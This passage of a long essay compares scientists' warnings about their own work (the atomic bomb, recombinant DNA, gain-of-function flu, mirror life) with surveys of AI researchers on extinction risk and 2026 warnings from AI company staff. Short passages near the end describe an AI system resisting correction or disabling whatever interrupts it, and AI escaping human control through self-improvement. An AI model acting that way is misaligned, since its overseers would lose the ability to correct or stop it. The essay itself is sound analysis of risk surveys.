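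Leo Szilard, who had helped write the report, tried a petition next. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) had 70 signatures from Chicago, including Szilard's, and another 67 from Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The signers asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and in that case to weigh the moral responsibility himself. Neither President Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important", probably to retaliate against them.

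In the same month, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. The results are in Daniels (1945), *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
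| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo quotes a writer who says the results seemed to suit whoever was interpreting them, and the figures do support different readings. The first three options all allowed full military use eventually, and 87% chose one of them. But 85% rejected the first option, the one closest to what the government did. The interpretation also depends heavily on whether people took "a military demonstration in Japan" to mean an attack on a military target or a display that killed nobody.

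Most of the scientists who voted in the poll wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the bomb's full use, but many fewer were willing to protest by signing the petition. According to Gizmodo's source, about 250 scientists were asked, so fewer than a third signed, even if every Chicago signer was among them.

After the war, some of the scientists who had argued against the bombing of Hiroshima founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public about nuclear weapons. The arms race they had predicted began anyway.

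### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, who worked on tumour viruses at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped and settled in people. Berg was annoyed at first, but after asking other colleagues he could not rule out the danger, and he postponed the experiment.

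By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made the technique much easier. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards and, by a smaller margin, to publish the letter. The Academy asked Berg for help. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, published an open letter in *Science*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins, or genes from animal viruses. They admitted they were worried about potential harm and had little evidence of actual harm.

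Scientists appear to have kept to the pause, although nobody had the power to enforce it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end it. They ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each rank with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so they could not live outside the lab. Most work could resume under these rules, but the most dangerous kinds had to wait.

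Some of those present thought the whole exercise was a mistake. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that temporary guidelines would harden into law. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause lifted. On the other side, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that nobody can recall a new form of life once it has escaped, and activists complained that biologists were regulating themselves. Lawyers at the meeting reminded the participants that they could be sued if anyone was hurt, which seems to have helped them agree.

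In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules that were in some ways stricter than those proposed at Asilomar. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT, and let it resume only after a panel of residents had studied the matter for months. Specialists in infectious disease later concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to start an epidemic. NIH researchers tested a bad case by putting a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that the virus infected mice far less readily this way than by itself. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had called for an even wider pause in 1974, changed his mind after years of developing weakened bacteria. NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 onwards, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

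Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible caution. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported hazard to public health, and he credited the meeting with winning the public's trust. Watson came to regard the alarm as a mistake that wasted biologists' time and money and frightened people for no good reason.

Both readings fit the facts, including the absence of accidents, since an imaginary danger would have caused none with or without the rules. Much of the evidence that the danger was small came from studies prompted by the alarm, and nobody had it in 1974. The formal pause lasted only about seven months, which seems a small sacrifice for finding out. The critics have a better case against the years of strict rules that followed, when some experiments required expensive laboratories that few universities had.

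The danger was also less severe than extinction. The letter's signers worried about drug-resistant infections and cancer, and the worst outcome they could plausibly have had in mind was an epidemic.

### The dispute over gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from one person to another. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic threat and which changes health authorities should watch for. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new ability.

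Fouchier told journalists that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, but most of the alarm came from people who did not do such experiments. Paul Keim, an anthrax specialist who chaired a committee that advises the American government on biosecurity, said anthrax was not scary at all compared with the virus. In December 2011 his committee recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work.

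In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments so that governments and the public could discuss them. The pause lasted until January 2013. During that time, the committee reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, though a minority still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. Both papers were then published. The researchers had described the pause as time to explain the benefits of their work, and when they ended it, they said its aims had been met in many countries.

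The argument started again in 2014, after accidents at American government laboratories. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. In July a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, issued a statement asking for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. More than 300 people eventually signed it. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do this research safely and that public health depended on it. More than 200 people, many of them virologists, signed its statement.

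The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the Cambridge group, had tried to estimate the danger with Tom Inglesby in a 2014 article in *mBio*. They started from the record of American high-containment laboratories, where workers had accidentally infected themselves about twice in every thousand laboratory-years. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that spread widely, which gave a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory did such work. They put the expected death toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million people per laboratory-year. The upper figure assumes a pandemic that kills about 1.4 billion people.

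Fouchier argued that general accident rates did not apply to his own laboratory, which had vaccinated staff, sealed cabinets and plans for quarantine. He calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than three million times less often than the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates implies.

Fouchier's figure can't be right as an overall estimate, though he had good reason to say that his precautions mattered. To accept it, we would have to be almost certain that nobody had overlooked a way for the virus to get out, and the 2014 accidents happened in laboratories that also had strict rules. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is at least based on actual accidents, though it is rough because it relies on a handful of past infections with other germs.

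Even their worst case is a global catastrophe rather than extinction. It would have killed about a fifth of the people then alive and left well over five billion survivors.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS, though it soon exempted some projects. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began requiring a special review for the riskiest proposals. Reviewers approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

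The COVID-19 pandemic made research on dangerous pathogens far more political, because a laboratory origin remained possible. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy on such research, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, and some of the affected scientists denied that their work fitted the description. Officials missed the deadline, so at the start of 2026 the pause was still in force without a settled rule on which research it covered.

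### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists have made mirror versions of individual molecules. Some of these might make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

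In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that work. The group also included the genome pioneer Craig Venter, two Nobel laureates, and specialists in immunology and ecology.

"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, argues that bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules could evade the defences of living things, which work largely by recognising shapes. Immune systems that evolved to detect ordinary bacteria might fail to notice mirror ones, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. If mirror bacteria could feed and multiply outdoors, they might spread through soil and water and infect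 people, animals and plants. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of species. Drugs might protect some people, but treating whole ecosystems would be impossible.

People could catch mirror bacteria from their surroundings, so infection with them is one of the few proposed biological routes to extinction that isolation might not block. Every step of this route is uncertain. For example, biologists disagree about whether mirror bacteria could find enough food in nature, since many nutrients come in the wrong form for them.

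No calculation like the one in LA-602 is available for mirror bacteria. "Confronting risks of mirror life" estimates that making one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. It asks funders not to support work with that aim unless someone can show that it is safe, but supports continued research on mirror molecules.

Some scientists thought this went too far. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared it to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell was still far out of reach and that broad restrictions could block useful research. Much of the disagreement is about which work to restrict. Some of the tools that would help chemists make mirror medicines would also bring a mirror cell closer, so banning only the finished organism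 might come too late, while banning the tools would hinder work on those medicines now.

The warning about mirror life has so far had more success than most. Scientists discussed it in February 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror organisms. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* listed mirror life among the dangers in its annual statement and criticized governments for still having no plan for it. Restraint is voluntary in most places, and nobody has yet had to abandon a nearly finished mirror cell.

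### Who raised the alarm, and what became of the work

Teller, Franck, Szilard, Berg and Adamala all warned about dangers in their own work, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists ignore the dangers they create. The flu dispute fits this pattern less well because most of the early critics came from neighbouring fields. Similarly, the biotechnology researchers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed tended to worry about neighbouring fields.

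Usually only a few scientists raised the alarm. A minority of the Chicago scientists signed Szilard's petition, and eleven people signed the letter that halted the DNA experiments. Asilomar is the main case where most of the specialists present agreed to restrict their own work, and they did so in order to resume it. Physicists built the hydrogen bomb, and biologists returned to research on recombinant DNA and, with interruptions, on flu. Mirror life is the exception so far, but it was also the easiest to stop, because few people were working on it and no product or weapon depended on it.

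Physicists found it much easier to check for an accident than to question what they were trying to build. Bethe quickly answered Teller's question about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which allowed the work to continue. Franck's question about what would happen if the bomb worked had no such quick answer, and taking it seriously might have meant not using the bomb. Asilomar's organisers similarly left biological weapons off the agenda, around the time the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop them using the new genetics.

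That programme is a reason not to generalise too far from these four cases, which are famous because somebody spoke up. Tens of thousands of people worked on Soviet biological weapons, in violation of a treaty their government had signed. For nearly two decades, hardly any of them told the outside world. Many may not have known the purpose of their work, and those who did had good reason to be afraid. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

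## What surveys of AI researchers find

Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about the dangers of their work, and the two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, the median researcher gives a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. In the other, only about 3% of researchers name existential risk as their biggest concern.

### The AI Impacts surveys

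The 10% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project directed by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Her team invites everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues, originally two conferences and, since 2023, five conferences and a journal. It pays people about $50 to take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

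*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which researchers divided their probability among five possible long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst, which the survey described as extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". Researchers also judged a standard argument for alarm, that AI could set off an explosion of intelligence by speeding up its own improvement. Half thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

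Later rounds asked more directly how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. For example, IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gave 5% as the mean.

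The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It removed people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580 replies. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was larger.

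| Survey taken | People analysed | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

The median on the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can make the median jump. If 49% of people answer 10% and the rest answer 5%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if another 2% of people switch to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad, depending on the question, according to the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.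 In 2024 the share was 51% across three versions of the direct question, and the mean on the general version had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

These researchers also disagree widely with one another. In 2024, about half of them gave less than 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and the Los Angeles Times reported it. Half of the surveyed researchers had already given at least 10%, though for a broader outcome and mostly without a deadline.

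That outcome is broader than extinction, because "severe disempowerment" could leave billions of people alive. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of her methods from October 2025, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction. She thinks it may be a small part, since some of them wrote in about other dangers. Quoting the 10% as the chance of extinction is therefore a mistake, as it is with Ord's 1 in 6.

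### What researchers want done

In 2024, 72% of the researchers who answered wanted more research on AI safety, up from 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% from a separate survey, which defined safety broadly enough to include making systems robust and trustworthy. A researcher who only wanted fewer software failures could therefore have said yes.

Respondents were more divided about slowing down. When AI Impacts asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown, but only from 5% to 9%. This split may be consistent with the median respondent's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster. Some may think faster progress will save more lives than it endangers, and others may support safety research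 but doubt that a slowdown would make AI any safer.

All of these answers predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026. A small poll gives some indication of researchers' views since then. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI, and almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity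 in the long run.

Cybernews polled 103 people, so each of these percentages could be off by about ten points even if the sample had been random. Its questions also differed from those AI Impacts asked, so the poll can't show that researchers have become more supportive of a slowdown.

### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in the summer of 2024. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys from people working in more than 90 countries, about three quarters of them at universities and research organisations.

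The UCL team distrusted probabilities and asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They got 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories, putting some answers into as many as three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
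| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". After reading and sorting most of the responses, Karanam thought researchers' concerns were far more varied and immediate than stories about extinction imply.

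The survey supports the second of these claims much better than the first. If every researcher in a field put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% but worried most about misinformation, because it is happening now, AI Impacts would find a median of 5% and the UCL team would find that nobody named existential risk. If instead 3% of researchers were certain that AI will kill everyone and the rest thought it impossible, the UCL team would find about 3% naming existential risk, while AI Impacts would find a median of zero. The UCL question mainly measures how people rank a risk, whereas AI Impacts' question measures how likely they think it is.

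The answers of AI Impacts' own respondents are the best evidence that the two results are compatible. In the latest round, they rated how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly set goals, though that is still a large share for a danger that critics call science fiction. If AI Impacts had asked these people for their single greatest worry, very few might have named extinction, even though half of them put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or higher.

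The ranking in the UCL table also depends on how the team defined its categories. The team might have counted a fear of losing control of AI under "existential risk" or under "alignment and control". Together these two categories cover up to 7.4% of answers, enough for fourth place, just ahead of jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment could bring the total to 12%, more than any single worry in the table. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could fall into several categories. But it also leaves out "malicious use", which could include the fear that a terrorist will design a virus with AI's help. Even on the most generous count, a large majority of researchers worried most about something else.

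Only 9% of the UCL respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. But many researchers who expect large benefits from AI also see high risks. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 21% were simply positive.

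### Who answers and who does not

Most people who receive these surveys don't respond. AI Impacts received responses from about 17% of those it contacted in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI's risks had often not opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who responded.

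Suppose 51% of the tenth of invited researchers who replied in 2024 gave a risk of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited could then range from about 5%, if none of the others would have given that answer, to about 95%, if all of them would have. The true share must lie well inside that range, but a narrower estimate requires some information about the people who didn't reply.

AI Impacts has several replies, all based on the 2023 round. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few of them quit because of the questions about extinction.

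The team also looked at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, meaning they had discussed the subject a few times at most. Their median was 5%, the same as everyone else's. People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire to raise the alarm about it, so campaigners can't have produced the 5% by taking part in large numbers.

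This is a strong reply to the claim that worried people inflated the figure, but it also makes the figure harder to cite as expert opinion. If people who can't remember ever thinking about a question give the same median as people who have studied it, 5% may simply be what an educated person says when a stranger wants a percentage for something terrible and unlikely. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, and argues that they matter mainly because they disprove the old assurance that nobody who works in AI is worried.

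The reply also doesn't account for researchers who decline because they disapprove of such surveys. In 2024 the team provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two gave reasons connected with their opinions, for example that such surveys draw attention away from other problems. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common such objections are.

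Some of the known biases skew the results in opposite directions. In 2023 women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people who expect AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be very dangerous. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were much more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

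AI Impacts compares its 15% response rate favourably with 4% for the UCL survey, but these figures don't measure the same thing. The 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. In the UCL survey, 7.6% of those invited started and 4.3% were included in the analysis. On the same measure, AI Impacts' rate in 2023 was still about twice as high. In its FAQ, AI Impacts also criticises the UCL team for discarding about 20% of completed surveys, though it discarded 23% of the replies it received in its own latest round.

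Both surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies. These companies publish much less than they used to, so fewer of their staff appear on author lists. Some of their employees have made alarming public statements, but nobody has surveyed a random sample of them.

### Two samples of people who chose to come

The size of these biases is easier to judge by comparison with groups that clearly do not represent AI researchers as a whole. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities. The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

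*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard. Before the event began, attendees answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% | 34% |
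| Harvard audience, before the event | 40–60% | 50.5% |

All four groups considered extinction or permanent disempowerment, but only the summit's question had a deadline, 2100. The Harvard audience's mean was about three times the AI researchers' mean. It was also higher than the mean for the summit attendees, many of whom work on the problem professionally.

The Harvard researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. The people in the room had chosen to come, belonged to a different population from the AI authors, picked a range instead of entering a number, and saw slightly different wording. More than two years had also passed, during which AI had become much more capable. With so many differences, it's unclear exactly how much of the gap comes from selection. But the AI Impacts results of December 2024 suggest that time alone explains little of it, since the mean among researchers had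 risen by only two points in fourteen months.

The problem with the summit figure is self-selection. People who think AI will probably go well have little reason to build a career around preventing a bad outcome, so we would expect a median of roughly 25% in such a group whether the true risk is high or low. The figure does show that even people who work full-time on existential risk mostly think humanity will survive with its future intact.

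### How much the wording matters

Answers to AI Impacts' questions can change drastically with the wording. In 2024 the respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the answers should be close, yet they are 56 years apart. Grace's team says it isn't clear why the difference is so large.

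Answers to the questions about extinction were steadier, but they varied with the wording in a way that is inconsistent. In 2023 the team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. One asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, one about the same outcome from AI advances within the next hundred years, and one about that outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI. The median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. The third answer should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The researchers were inconsistent only as a group, since each person saw just one version. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

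Grace replies that the finding is robust because the median was at least 5% in every version of the question. It is robust to the changes her team tried, but those versions were very similar and all asked for a percentage. In FRI's survey of the public, answers were about a million times lower when people gave them as odds.

AI Impacts doubts that this affected its own respondents much. A person who means one in a million but wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. Many others gave 10% or 50%, and these can't all be clumsy ways of expressing a tiny risk. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, even though they had had time to notice an absurd first guess.

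That is a good reason to think that the median researcher doesn't put the risk at one in a million, but it is less useful for deciding between 5% and, say, 1%. The quickest way to find out would be to phrase the question as odds for half of the next round's respondents.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The first criticism is the fairer one, since publishing papers on machine learning doesn't teach anyone how societies respond to danger. The second seems unfair to AI Impacts, which publishes the spread of answers and has always stressed how much they vary. AI Impacts also asks about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rulers, and half of the respondents in 2023 reached these questions before any mention of extinction.

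O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Some critics go further and suggest that it shapes its results to please its funders. Grace answers that this kind of work has been easy to fund, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then reintroduce it.

This answers the charge of deliberate distortion, but people can bias a survey unintentionally by choosing questions that seem natural to them. The UCL team could also have done this, since its paper criticises the attention given to extinction and its question makes a low figure for extinction likely. The best protection is to let others check the work. AI Impacts makes all its questions available and released its code with a reanalysis of the 2023 data in December 2024.

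### Does knowing more make researchers worry more?

In a 2025 study of why AI experts disagree, Severin Field surveyed 111 of them, about one in ten of those invited. Just over three quarters agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people overstated such risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think the warnings go too far and still want colleagues to take the danger seriously.

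Field also asked how familiar the experts were with ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as staying switched on, would be useful to systems with very different goals. Many had not heard of such ideas, and the least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with them. Field concluded that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

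That advice assumes that unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. A researcher who has never met the argument that a system could resist correction without malice may indeed see no reason for alarm. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about how it could go wrong. Friends and colleagues could also explain both, since a researcher who knows people working on AI safety will pick up the vocabulary and may pick up the attitude too.

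Another possibility is that Field's questions partly measured knowledge of jargon. An engineer may understand that a program set to maximise a score might disable whatever interrupts it, without knowing that philosophers have a name for this. Researchers who know the arguments well and reject them would weaken the link between familiarity and concern, but there may have been few of them among only 111 respondents.

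Two larger studies suggest that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains only a modest part of the disagreement. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents' answers varied little with how much they had thought about smarter-than-human machines. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics barely changed their estimates after weeks of studying the arguments. Most of them were superforecasters rather than AI researchers, so the comparison isn't perfect. But if ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for low concern, that much study should have changed their estimates more.

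### A survey that would settle more

The most useful change would be to survey fewer people and try much harder to reach them. Suppose a team picked 1,000 researchers at random and kept contacting them until 700 had answered. If 51% of the 700 put the risk at 10% or more, the share among all 1,000 would be between 36% and 66%, whatever the other 300 thought. With a 10% response rate, the range would be 5% to 95%. Paying each of the 700 $300 would cost $210,000, about twice what AI Impacts says it spent on payments in 2023. Grace has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

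The team would also need a better list of people to choose from. Researchers who publish conference papers are easy to find, but to survey those at the leading companies, the team would need each company to provide a complete staff list and let an outside group pick the names. Employees would have to be sure that their employers could never see their individual answers. Otherwise, those most worried about their employer's work might have the strongest reason to hide their concern.

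The questions should separate the outcomes that AI Impacts combines. Respondents could give separate probabilities for literal extinction by 2100, permanent disempowerment with most people still alive, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The team could ask a random half for percentages and the other half for odds. If the two groups' answers differed by a factor of a thousand, readers would know not to take either figure literally.

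The team should then ask the same people how much the danger worries them, where it ranks among AI's other problems and what they have done about it. Saeri and colleagues already asked their 272 experts about probability, severity and overall concern separately. Asking ordinary researchers the same questions would show directly how many of those who give a 10% chance of disaster still worry more about misinformation. To find out what respondents have done, the team could ask about specific acts that others can check, such as dropping a project, testing a system for dangerous abilities before release, or delaying a publication. Asking respondents what they believe their colleagues think would help test Nathan and Hyams's suggestion that scientists misjudge one another.

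To test Field's finding, the team could describe the safety arguments in plain words and ask respondents whether they already knew them. It could then give a random half of the sample a good explanation of the arguments, along with the best objections. If that half became more worried and stayed so a few months later, unfamiliarity would seem to be a cause of low concern. If not, the other explanations would become more plausible.

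People who expect different answers should write the survey questions together. AI Impacts and the UCL team would be obvious partners, since each has published criticisms of the other's methods. They could agree in advance which results would count against each side's view, and ask the same researchers every year, as FRI does with its expert panel. Changes between years would then reflect researchers changing their minds, not differences in who replied.

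## AI developers who warn of extinction and keep building

In 2026 more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies warned publicly about where their work might lead. Their companies kept building more powerful systems. Critics ask how anyone who believed the warnings could help build those systems, and whether the warnings deserve much weight.

### What company staff said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

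They asked for the ability to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown. They didn't mention extinction or give any probabilities. The 2023 statement did name extinction, but it asked for nothing specific.

In their personal comments, the signatories gave quite different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted it to become common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Christian Ryan of Anthropic was concerned about the liberties of the free world. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project want pacing mainly to reduce existential risk, but they accept in *How to pace the US frontier* that there are many other reasons to want it. People can support a precaution without expecting extinction, so it would be a mistake to count all 1,171 signatories as predicting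 it.

Jacob Coxon was much blunter. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound calm in the press had expressed fear in private. Outsiders can't check those private conversations. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried that it might cut corners as the pressure grew.

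Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. In the same reply, he gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low, but feared what might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

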